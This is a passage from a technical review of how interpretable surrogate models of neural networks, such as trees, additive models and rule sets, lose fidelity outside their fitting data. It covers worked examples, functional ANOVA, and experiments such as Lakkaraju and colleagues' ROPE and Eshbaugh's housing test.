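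Networks without ReLU units need different surrogates. A tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1, so the output of a tanh network approaches a constant along any ray, and the error of a tree leaf that predicts a constant stays bounded. Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolated well when their activation function resembled the target function, as when tanh networks learned a tanh function from training data that covered a wide enough range.

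### The slope depends on how training went

In Xu and colleagues' theorem, the final slope β_v depends on the training data as well as the direction. They prove that when the true function is linear, the network converges to it everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, holding one feature constant or restricting some features to positive values made the extrapolation error much larger. They compare such restricted data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The training settings also mattered, as one network trained on |x| extrapolated correctly and another with different settings did not.

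The random seed can also affect extrapolation. Suppose the network in the small example started training with a third unit, c·ReLU(x − 5), and all its training inputs lay in [0, 4]. The unit outputs zero on all of these inputs, so gradient descent never changes its weights, and c keeps its random initial value unless a separate penalty shrinks it. The network's output on [0, 4] is the same as before, but its slope beyond x = 5 is now 0.5 + c. If c is −0.5, the network gives 3.5 at x = 10. The flat-leaf tree, which predicts 2.875, is then off by 0.625, and the linear-leaf tree is off by 2.5. The analyst could not have determined which tree to choose from data in [0, 4]. Since Xu and colleagues' networks became nearly linear just outside the training data, they probably had few units that switch on far from the data, or only weak ones.

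All of these results concern networks trained directly on data. *TabularMath* (2026) also trained models directly on data, testing nine methods for tabular data on problems whose answers come from short programs. With 128 example rows, the pretrained model TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.999 on familiar problems. When nearly every answer lay above the training range, its median fell to 0.76, and none of the other eight methods had a positive median. As in surrogate fitting, the labels were exact outputs of a known function, which makes this test closer to that setting than most benchmarks are. However, the functions were programs rather than networks, and many programs need not become linear outside the data. Symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula, recovered every out-of-range answer in 72 of 100 tasks drawn from school mathematics problems. That may reflect the advantage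 described earlier for a surrogate family that contains the function it has to match.

### New combinations of familiar values

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points with two strongly correlated features and an outcome that depended only on x₁, and repeated this 100 times. Where there was data, the forests' predictions varied only with x₁. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x₂. Every leaf must contain training points, so a leaf that reaches an empty corner also extends horizontally or vertically into a region with data. Each tree's prediction there is therefore an average from one of the nearby occupied corners.

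A single tree surrogate would extrapolate the same way into corners of the feature space that have no data. The network it imitates may also be erratic there. In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained small neural networks on ten features, two of them correlated. The networks' estimated response to a correlated feature varied far more between runs than when all features were independent.

Additive models have a different problem with new combinations. Let the source network be

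$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and suppose that in the fitting data both features are 0 or both are 1. The network gives 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and the additive surrogate (x₁ + x₂)/2 matches it exactly. At (1, 0), where each value is familiar, the network gives 0 and the surrogate gives 0.5.

A different choice of curves would not have solved this. Any additive surrogate that fits the data must satisfy

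$$h_0 + h_1(0) + h_2(0) = 0, \qquad h_0 + h_1(1) + h_2(1) = 1$$

Adding these equations and regrouping the terms shows that the surrogate's predictions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) always sum to 1, but the network's outputs at those points sum to 0. An analyst can shift the error between the points, for example by using x₁ alone as the surrogate, but cannot remove it. A surrogate that used a joint function of x₁ and x₂ could match the network at both points, but the fitting data would still not determine its values there.

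Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study training data in which each example has only one active feature, such as a single drug, and test data that combine several. They note that an additive model extends easily to the combinations but rules out any interaction. Their method can recover interactions under strong assumptions, one of which is that random noise enters inside the interaction function and moves its argument beyond the values that the features alone would produce. They prove that, under these assumptions, the single-feature data determine the response to every combination. The method can't be used for surrogates of an ordinary network, because the network's outputs contain no noise.

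### How additive curves depend on the population

An additive surrogate's curves can depend strongly on the population it is fitted to, even when every combination of values is common. On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is the logical AND of the two features. If the features are independent, the best additive surrogate under squared error raises its prediction by exactly P(x₂ = 1) when x₁ goes from 0 to 1. The curve for x₁ therefore rises by 0.9 in a population where 90% of people have x₂ = 1, but by only 0.1 where 10% do. Depending on the population, a reader could conclude that x₁ matters a great deal to the same network or hardly at all.

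Statisticians describe such effects with the functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a sum of pieces:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The pieces need a further condition, since otherwise one could move part of f₁ into f₁₂ without changing the total. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, set out the condition that Giles Hooker adopted in 2007 for dependent features. Each piece must be orthogonal, under the input distribution, to every function of a smaller subset of its own features:

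$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[f_S(x_S)\, g_T(x_T)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } T \subsetneq S \text{ and every } g_T$$

The interaction f₁₂ then contains only what no function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone can capture. With two features, f₀ + f₁ + f₂ is the best additive fit, so an additive surrogate approaches it with enough data. Because the expectation is over P, a change in P generally changes the pieces.

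With three or more dependent features, the surrogate's curves can differ from the ANOVA pieces. Let each feature be −1 or 1, with x₂ and x₃ independent and evenly split, and let the network compute the product x₂x₃. Suppose x₁ equals that product 95% of the time. The functional ANOVA assigns everything to f₂₃ and nothing to x₁, which the network ignores. An additive surrogate cannot express the product, so its best fit is 0.9x₁, with an R² of 0.81. Someone reading the surrogate would believe that the network relies only on x₁. If x₁ becomes independent of x₂ and x₃, R² drops to −0.81.

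Ferrere and colleagues ensure that the pieces are unique by assuming that the input density stays above some positive minimum throughout a box. Data on the line x₁ = x₂ violate this assumption. Any function h(x₁) − h(x₂) is zero on that line, so an analyst could add it to the surrogate and change both curves without affecting any prediction under P. In experiments on several datasets, Ferrere and colleagues found that single-feature and pairwise pieces usually captured most of the variance in a model's output. This is encouraging for additive surrogates with pairwise terms, but the variance is measured under P.

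The slope assigned to a feature also depends on how its additive component is defined. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) takes the linear function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two normal features of correlation ρ. Under a version of the ANOVA that averages over the other feature given x₁, the component for x₁ becomes (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁. With both coefficients equal to 1 and ρ = 0.9, its slope is 1.9. An additive surrogate fitted by least squares recovers the correct slope of 1, because the function is additive.

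Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, measured how the decomposition of a real surrogate depends on the input distribution. They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and decomposed it under different assumed distributions. The total prediction never changed, but the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably. COMPAS is not known to be a neural network, so this is evidence about additive surrogates in general. The same researchers also trained a model directly on Californian house prices. Its raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, where there was no data. This peak disappeared once they moved the single-feature effects out of the interaction. *Functional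 ANOVA with Multiple Distributions (2018)* concludes more generally that an analyst with several plausible input distributions has several decompositions. The doctor at the second hospital has this problem whenever her patients differ from the first hospital's.

### Labels can agree while confidence diverges

For classifiers, a growing gap between outputs need not change any label. For example, we can turn the two-unit network into a classifier that labels an input positive when f(x) exceeds 1.5, with the probability of a positive label given by the logistic function of f(x) − 1.5. We can convert the eight-leaf tree in the same way. The network crosses 1.5 at x = 1.5, which is also a boundary between two leaves, so the labels match for every x, inside and outside the range.

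The two models' probabilities are close on the fitting data. At x = 4 the network's is 82% and the tree's is 80%. The network's probability rises to 98.9% at x = 10 and above 99.99% at x = 20, while the tree's stays at 80%. Suppose the hospital refers every positive case with a probability below 90% to a specialist. In the fitting range, it would refer all the positive cases whichever model it used. Beyond x = 5.4, it would refer none of them using the network and all of them using the tree. Someone who used the tree to predict the specialist's workload for those cases would greatly overestimate it, despite 100% label fidelity.

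Hein and colleagues prove that this growth in confidence is typical of ReLU classifiers. Far enough along a ray, each class's score changes linearly with distance. Unless two classes have identical linear formulas, which is very unlikely in a trained network, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing along almost every direction, and the probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. They tested this by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, since pixel values have an upper limit. The theorem assumes inputs have no such limit, so it is of little use for a feature like age.

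Changing the network can prevent the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from the data. This could reduce a surrogate's label fidelity. If the extra class never wins on the fitting data, a tree fitted to the network's labels has no leaf for it, so far from the data the tree will still predict one of the original classes while the network predicts the extra one.

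Labels can diverge for ordinary networks too. Suppose a network labels an input positive when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate is a tree that tests one feature at a time. Inside any fixed square, a tree with enough leaves can approximate the slanted boundary arbitrarily closely with a staircase. Far enough out, the result of every test depends only on the feature's sign, so the tree gives a single label to almost all of each quadrant. The network's boundary cuts two of the four quadrants in half, so the tree agrees with the network along at most 75% of directions, however many leaves it has.

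## Tabular experiments with two populations

Lakkaraju and colleagues used court, school and health records to fit surrogates to a neural network on one population and measure their fidelity on another. Their paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, appears to be the earliest direct measurement of a fidelity gap on real tabular data. Every standard method they tried lost fidelity on the second population. Their own method, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), lost much less, although some versions of it had low fidelity even on the first population.

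### Three datasets, each from two places

The bail records cover about 31,000 defendants released by courts in two US states between 1990 and 2009, labelled by whether they committed new crimes. The school records cover about 19,000 students from two districts, labelled by whether they graduated on time. The health records cover about 22,000 patients from two Californian counties, labelled by whether they had a diabetes diagnosis. For each dataset, Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted the surrogates on one randomly chosen state, district or county and tested them on the other. The source network had five layers, and fidelity was the share of cases in which the surrogate and the network gave the same label.

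Lakkaraju and colleagues tested three existing methods. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP also gives a linear account of a single prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Neither produces a global surrogate, so the team built one from each method by choosing K representative people, keeping the linear model for each, and labelling everyone else with the model of the nearest representative. MUSE produces a global surrogate directly. Its outer rules pick out groups of people, and its inner rules assign labels within each group. The team gave MUSE K outer rules so that all the surrogates would be about the same size.

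| Surrogate | Bail: first state → second | School: first district → second | Health: first county → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |

LIME and SHAP lost about 12 to 19% of their original fidelity, and MUSE lost 21 to 23%. The fidelity gaps ranged from 8 percentage points (SHAP on the school records) to 18 (MUSE on the health records). The network assigns one of two labels, so giving every student the more common one would match it at least half the time. MUSE's fidelity of 0.51 in the second district is hardly better than that.

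Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that MUSE did worst because it relies entirely on the fitting data, whereas LIME and SHAP also query the network on altered inputs. That may be right, but MUSE also uses rules where the other two use linear models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

The two populations don't have to be very different to produce gaps like these. LIME's disagreement with the network on the bail records rose from 21% to 36%. By the density-ratio bound, some kind of defendant must be at least 1.7 times as common in the second state, which is a modest change. The paper doesn't report how much the populations differ, so readers can't check whether the gaps are larger or smaller than expected for that shift.

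The first figure in each pair is fidelity on the fitting data, so the gaps may include some ordinary overfitting. If LIME's fidelity on new defendants from the first state were 0.75, for example, only 11 of the 15 points would come from the move to another state. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since it would be between one and two points at 95% confidence even with only 5,000 people in the second population. But each dataset covers only one shift, in one direction, and the table doesn't show how much fidelity varies across retrained networks.

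Fidelity fell by similar amounts when Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the network with boosted trees, a random forest or a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin). LIME and SHAP lost 11 to 19% of their fidelity, and MUSE lost 14 to 25%. The surrogates of the support vector machine had the highest fidelity on the fitting data, but their fidelity also fell. LIME agreed with the support vector machine on 93% of patients in the first county and 75% in the second, so disagreement more than tripled.

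### Varying one property of the data at a time

For their synthetic tests, Lakkaraju and colleagues generated datasets of 5,000 points with two to ten normally distributed features, trained a five-layer network on each, and fitted the surrogates. They then changed only the correlations, only the means, or only the variances, drew new points, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

When the correlations changed, MUSE lost the most fidelity and LIME and SHAP lost almost as much, while ROPE lost less than 10%. When the means changed, MUSE lost fidelity even under small changes, but the results for LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE's than to MUSE's. Changes in variance gave similar results. The correlation results fit the earlier argument about missing information.

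However, the labels in these datasets were random, so the network's boundary reflects only memorised noise. Surrogates may copy such a boundary quite differently from one that follows a real pattern, and the ranking of methods may not carry over to data with real patterns. The correlation experiment, as described, is also impossible for some draws. It gives every pair of features the same correlation, drawn from anywhere between −1 and 1, but ten features cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/9.

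### How ROPE fits a surrogate for shifted data

ROPE minimises the surrogate's average mismatch with the network under the worst of many shifted copies of P, instead of under P itself. A shift δ adds the same amounts to everyone's features, such as two years to every patient's age. If Δ is the set of allowed shifts, the aim is to find

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

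Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted surrogates that survive small changes to a handful of features. The natural set would allow changes to at most s features, each by at most m, but that set is not convex, which makes it hard to search. They limit the total change instead:

$$\Delta = \Big\{\delta : \sum_i |\delta_i| \le s,\;\; |\delta_i| \le m \text{ for every } i\Big\}$$

With s = 2 and m = 1, a shift can move two features by one unit each, or ten features by 0.2 each. As long as m is at most 1, the new set contains all the shifts in the natural one. A shift of one unit could mean a year of age or a standard deviation, depending on how the analyst scaled the data.

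Finding the worst shift for the whole population can be intractable, so ROPE minimises an upper bound that takes the maximum separately for each person:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on the first of two patients only if her blood pressure rises by a unit, and on the second only if his glucose rises by a unit. If Δ allows only one of these changes at a time, applying the same shift to both patients produces at most 50% disagreement, but the bound is 100% because it moves each patient to their own worst position. The bound is therefore pessimistic for uniform shifts, but it also covers any population created by moving each patient by some allowed amount, including populations with different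 correlations. In the two-feature example, raising x₁ while leaving x₂ alone is enough to expose the wrong rule. The bound does not cover patients who differ from everyone in the fitting data by more than Δ allows.

For a linear surrogate, ROPE uses adversarial training. It draws a person from the fitting data and calculates how sensitive the mismatch is to each feature. It then finds the allowed shift that should increase the mismatch most, by moving the most sensitive features by m each until the total reaches s. It compares the surrogate with the network at the shifted input, adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the mismatch there, and moves on to the next person. The weak point is the sensitivity calculation, which is only a local approximation. If the network returns only labels, its output is constant except at the decision boundary, so the calculation reflects how the surrogate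 would change and can miss a nearby point where the network's label changes.

Rule sets have no weights to adjust gradually, so ROPE draws a fixed number of random shifts. It counts a rule as wrong for a person if the rule applies to her and the network's label for her differs from the rule's under at least one shift. A local search then looks for a small set of rules that covers many people with few such errors. To keep the search tractable, ROPE uses only the person's original features to check whether a rule applies, which can penalise a correct rule. Suppose the network labels patients high-risk from the age of 80, and a rule does the same. If one of the shifts takes a year off an 80-year-old's age, the network's label changes, and ROPE counts the rule as wrong for her.

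ROPE's objective also supports a common use of surrogates, asking what would happen if a single feature changed. For models that predict a number, Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the bound on the average absolute mismatch is ε, then changing one feature by up to m changes the outputs of the surrogate and the network by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average over P.

### A small drop can hide low fidelity

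Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE with a single logistic regression, a single rule set, and two versions that divide the fitting data into K clusters and fit a separate model to each. All four versions lost between 0 and 7% of their fidelity when the source was the five-layer network.

| ROPE surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
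| One rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| K logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| K rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

On the bail records, the fidelity of the single-model versions fell by only 3% and 5%, compared with 19% for LIME and 13% for SHAP. But they ended at 0.59 and 0.61 in the second state, below LIME's 0.64 and SHAP's 0.66, so either of the older methods would have been a better guide to how the network would treat defendants there. A surrogate that gives everyone the same label could also have a very small drop, because its fidelity changes only if the network starts giving that label more or less often.

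Results on the other datasets are more mixed. The single rule set beat all three older methods in the second school district and tied with LIME in the second county, while the single logistic regression never beat both LIME and SHAP. When the source was the support vector machine, both single-model versions beat every older method on all three datasets. A simple model may be enough for some sources, which a single summary of ROPE's drops does not show.

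The versions with K models provide stronger evidence. ROPE's K logistic regressions and LIME's K linear models are surrogates of the same size and similar kind, and both matched the network on 79% of defendants in the first state. In the second state, ROPE matched it on 74% and LIME on 64%. ROPE's lead grew from one or two points before the shift to 12 points on the school records and 7 on the health records after it. This also suggests that overfitting explains little of LIME's drop, since ROPE's surrogate has about as many weights and lost only five points on the bail records from overfitting and the shift combined. This explanation is uncertain, however, because training against shifted inputs may itself reduce overfitting.

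It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the worst-case objective. ROPE fits each model to a whole cluster of people, while LIME fits each model around one person and wasn't designed to label a whole region. The experiments don't compare ROPE with the same clustered models fitted without that objective. The older methods tested also don't include a plain decision tree or an additive model, two of the most common global surrogates.

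Lakkaraju and colleagues also used readable source models to test whether ROPE recovers how a source works. They trained a logistic regression on bail data from one state and built surrogates for it with data from the other. The distance between the source's weights and the surrogate's was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic regression, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. When the source was a rule set, ROPE's single rule set shared 6.23 rules with it on average, compared with 4.39 for MUSE. These results favour ROPE on internal fidelity, but the distance between weights is a rough measure, because doubling every weight and the constant in a logistic regression can greatly increase the distance without changing any of the model's labels.

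### Later evidence on trees and additive models

No one appears to have published a replication of the bail, school and health experiments, and very few later studies measure a readable surrogate's fidelity on a second tabular population. One exception is Eshbaugh's test of a linear surrogate on Californian housing data, where fidelity collapsed in the lowest-income tail but not in the highest. For trees and additive models, the closest evidence comes from comparisons between groups within one population.

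In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted both kinds of surrogate to neural networks and compared their fidelity across groups in held-out data. All the groups were present in the fitting data, but the results still indicate what would happen if the mix of groups changed. Their main measure is the average fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group. This equals the fidelity gap between the original population and one made up entirely of that group, provided the group's members are similar in both.

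| Data and groups | Additive surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Deaths in intensive care, by sex | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (five groups) | 13.5 points | 11.5 points |

On three of the four datasets, even an extreme change in the mix of groups would lower the fidelity of a tree or an additive surrogate by only about a point. The large gaps on the bar-exam data depended on the source model. When Balagopalan and colleagues replaced the network with a logistic regression, the additive surrogate's gap fell from 13.5 points to 0.9 and the tree's from 11.5 to 3.7. An additive model can represent a logistic regression exactly, so this fits the earlier result that a shift does less harm when the surrogate's family contains the source. But the bar-exam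 test set had only about 2,000 people in five groups, so the figure for the worst-served group may partly reflect chance.

Oversampling the smaller groups when fitting the trees did not reliably reduce the gaps, perhaps partly because the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Balagopalan and colleagues also found no gap for SHAP when they recomputed it for each person using all the features, because the contributions then add up to the network's output by construction. The 12 to 18% losses for SHAP in the ROPE experiments therefore come from applying one person's explanation to other people.

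A surrogate may diverge more from its source network on a group that is entirely missing from the fitting data. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) tested this with images, training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" after removing some groups from the training data. The two agreed less often on the missing groups than on the others. The student was not interpretable, so the result shows only that more flexible models also have this problem.

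Several recent studies report high fidelity for surrogates of tabular models but measure it on held-out data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates that reached a mean R² of 0.976 on test inputs, against 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so the small gain in fit came with a considerable loss of readability. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four criteria for a faithful surrogate of a pretrained network for tables. One is that the surrogate's probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or higher, averaged over 49 datasets. One such surrogate averaged 0.890 with a standard deviation of 0.114, so it met the criterion but probably fell below 0.85 on a fair number of datasets.

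High held-out fidelity also does not single out one surrogate. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) trained networks to copy other networks on three tabular tasks. One of its copying methods achieved fidelity above 0.91 on every task, yet many individuals could receive different predictions from copies that were almost equally faithful.

Other studies test readable models on shifted tables but measure accuracy. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with pairwise terms to LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on 40 regression datasets. For each dataset, a search algorithm held out a compact region from the middle of the data for testing. The additive model's performance fell less than LightGBM's in these regions (p = 0.006). Neither model was fitted to imitate the other, so the result doesn't measure fidelity. But it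 suggests that the two model families interpolate differently, which would matter if one were a surrogate for the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the question of whether readable models generalise differently under shift "largely unanswered".

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained networks on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of three clinical datasets, evolved rule sets to match the networks' labels, and tested both in the tails. But they compared how well each model performed the clinical task there, which does not show how often the two agree.

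*ShapShift* reports the largest recent test of tree surrogates on real population shifts, using 250 pairs of US census populations from different states and years. The test measures how much of the change in a network's average prediction a tree can account for. The tree accounts for the part caused by changes in the share of people in each leaf, which leaves any change in the network's average prediction within a leaf unexplained. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the total change with eight-leaf trees grown specifically to keep it small.

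Ordinary trees did much worse. In an example with diabetes data, the network's average prediction was 0.083 higher for people with a high family risk than for people with a low risk. An ordinary ten-leaf tree left 73% of that difference unexplained, compared with 8.1% for the specially grown tree. The ordinary tree had therefore grouped together people whom the network scored quite differently in the two populations, even though *ShapShift* grew it on data from both.

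A small unexplained share doesn't guarantee high fidelity, however. Suppose the network labels half the people in a leaf as positive in both populations. The leaf adds nothing to the unexplained change, but whichever label the tree assigns will disagree with the network's for half of them. An analyst could also use the census data to test fidelity directly, by fitting a tree to the network's labels in one state and counting how often the two agree in another.

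## Surrogates that predict better than their source network

A surrogate can lose fidelity on a new population by correctly labeling cases that its network gets wrong. Suppose that at the second hospital the invented network labels 80% of patients correctly and the tree labels 88% correctly. The tree is then right and the network wrong for at least 8% of patients. As with the DNA promoter trees, the tree's answers in those cases help a doctor who wants a diagnosis but mislead one who uses the tree to predict the network's output.

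A surrogate that was always right would agree with the network on only those inputs the network got right, so its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy. If that accuracy were 95% at the first hospital and 80% at the second, this surrogate would have a fidelity gap of 15 percentage points.

For models that predict a number, let y be the true answer and D the root-mean-square difference between f and g. Since g − y equals (f − y) − (f − g), squaring and averaging gives

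$$\mathbb{E}[(g-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] + D^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-y)(f-g)]$$

The surrogate is more accurate than the network only if the last average is larger than D²/2. This requires the network's output to lie above the surrogate's mostly where the network is too high, and below it mostly where the network is too low. When the surrogate is more accurate, using its errors to estimate the network's will underestimate them. In small transformers, a simplified copy with one-hot attention (each position attends to a single other position) sometimes outperforms the original.

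### House prices at the extremes of income

Eshbaugh found such a reversal in a test on Californian housing data and presented it in April 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations. Each row describes a block from the 1990 census, and the models predict its median house value from features such as income, house age and location. The table gives fidelity and the root-mean-square errors against the true values.

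| Blocks by income | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% (fitting range) | 0.651 | $51,900 | $71,800 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | $54,800 | $67,600 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | $92,700 | $84,100 |

The linear surrogate's error is $19,900 larger than the network's in the middle range but $8,600 smaller in the highest tenth. Fidelity is almost the same in both, so fidelity scores alone don't reveal the reversal. If a lender used the network to value houses in rich areas, an auditor who tested the surrogate instead would overestimate the accuracy of the valuations.

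The drop to 0.289 in the lowest tenth looks like a large fidelity gap, but it's hard to interpret. *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (2025), an earlier version of Eshbaugh's paper, defines the score as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The fraction computed within each income group roughly doubles, from 0.349 in the middle to 0.711 in the lowest tenth. The mean squared mismatch may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while the variance of the network's predictions halved, which is plausible if poor blocks have a narrower range of house values. Eshbaugh's results table reports neither quantity separately.

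The errors in the table give a rough estimate of D if we assume that the network's errors are unrelated to its differences from the surrogate. The last average in the earlier equation is then zero, and D² is the difference between the two squared errors. This makes D about $50,000 in the middle range and $40,000 in the lowest tenth. On this estimate, the two models are closer in dollars among the poorest blocks, even though R² is less than half as high there. The assumption is reasonable in the middle range, where the network had training data. It may fail in the lowest tenth, and it must be false in the highest, where the surrogate has the smaller error.

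Still, an R² of 0.289 means that the surrogate accounts for little of the variation in the network's predictions among poor blocks, so it is a weak guide to why the network values one of them above another. R² is less useful for judging how many dollars apart the two models' predictions are. The same limitation applies to the highest tenth, where R² is nearly the same as in the middle. If the network's predictions had twice as much variance there as in the middle, the mean squared mismatch would be almost twice as large.

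Eshbaugh's poster also leaves unclear whether he used one surrogate throughout. It describes training on the middle 80% and evaluating on the tails, which suggests that he did. But its formal definition uses the best linear fit to whichever distribution is being scored, which, read literally, would require a new line for each group. In that case, 0.289 would measure how nonlinear the network is among poor blocks, and the results would not show how well a surrogate fitted to the middle works on the tails. The poster also doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for the three groups. Because a network's slope outside its training range can depend on the random seed, the $8,600 advantage might shrink or disappear with another network.

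### Functional linear models of physics networks

Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, set out to build surrogates that extrapolate better than their networks. The input to each network is a 28 × 28 grid of values, such as the stiffness of a material at each point. The surrogate adds up weighted totals of the grid, and in its simplest form is

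$$g(s) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k \iint \psi_k(\zeta, \eta)\, s(\zeta, \eta)\, d\zeta\, d\eta$$

where s is the input and each ψₖ is a fixed pattern of weights. One pattern treats all points equally, for example, and another emphasises points near one corner. Arzani and colleagues drew up libraries of between 58 and 2,162 candidate terms, some of them nonlinear, and fitted the coefficients to the network's outputs. They usually added a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, so that a person can read the rest as a formula.

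The models were tested on physical simulations outside the training range. The table gives mean absolute errors against the simulations, not against the network. The last column is for a model of the same type fitted to the simulation data instead of to the network.

| Task | Network: training → shifted | Surrogate: training → shifted | Fitted to data: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in a stretched material, MNIST patterns | 4.57 → 23.98 | 7.54 → 12.53 | 8.93 |
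| Energy in a stretched material, EMNIST patterns | 9.55 → 141.69 | 9.29 → 116.88 | 90.57 |
| Peak flow speed in a porous medium | 0.0038 → 0.17 | 0.011 → 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Map of flow speed in a porous medium | 0.0019 → 0.014 | 0.0057 → 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| Map of flow speed in a narrowed artery | 0.00058 → 0.014 | 0.0042 → 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Stress on the artery wall | 0.0018 → 0.18 | 0.0018 → 0.046 | 0.042 |

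The surrogate was more accurate than the network on shifted inputs in five of the six comparisons. Arzani and colleagues don't report how far the two models disagreed on these inputs, but the average disagreement must lie between the difference and the sum of the two models' errors. For wall stress, it was therefore at most 0.0036 on the training data and at least 0.134 on the shifted data, more than thirty times as much. For peak flow speed, it grew at least sevenfold. It must also have grown for the EMNIST patterns and the artery's flow map, but the figures for the other two tasks don't show whether it did. Wall stress had both the surrogate's largest relative advantage in accuracy and the largest demonstrable increase in disagreement.

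Models fitted directly to the data (last column) extrapolated at least as well as the surrogates on every task, so the advantage seems to come from the model family, with little contribution from the network. A sum of smooth weighted averages is less able than a flexible network to fit details of the training data that don't hold outside it.

Some of the improvement may be unrelated to extrapolation. The surrogate had the smaller error in four of the six comparisons on held-out simulations from the original range, although the difference for peak flow speed was not statistically significant. The network that mapped flow speed in the porous medium had only 225 simulations for training and validation combined. Its error was 0.0019 on the training data but 0.0087 on held-out data, where the surrogate's error was 0.0062. The gap between the network's two errors suggests that it was overfitted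 before any shift.

For the peak-flow result, Arzani and colleagues first tried their usual sparse fit. It did poorly against the network on the shifted data, so they switched to a penalty that keeps most of the 128 terms. The shifted data therefore helped them choose the method, and the surrogate that beat the network is harder to interpret than a sparse one.

### A formula from a graph network

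Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, replaced the parts of a graph network with formulas. A graph network represents objects as nodes. One function turns each pair of neighbouring objects into a "message", the network adds up the messages reaching each object, and a second function turns the total into a prediction. Cranmer and colleagues trained the network, searched for a short formula that matched each function, replaced the functions with the formulas, and then refitted the formulas' constants to the original data.

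They applied the method to a simulation with 215,854 dark matter halos, which are clumps of matter held together by gravity. The network predicted each halo's overdensity δ, the excess of matter at its location relative to the average. The resulting formula was

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|r_i - r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

where M is a halo's mass, r is its position and the C's are constants. Nearby halos count for more than distant ones, as one would expect from gravity. The formula's mean absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

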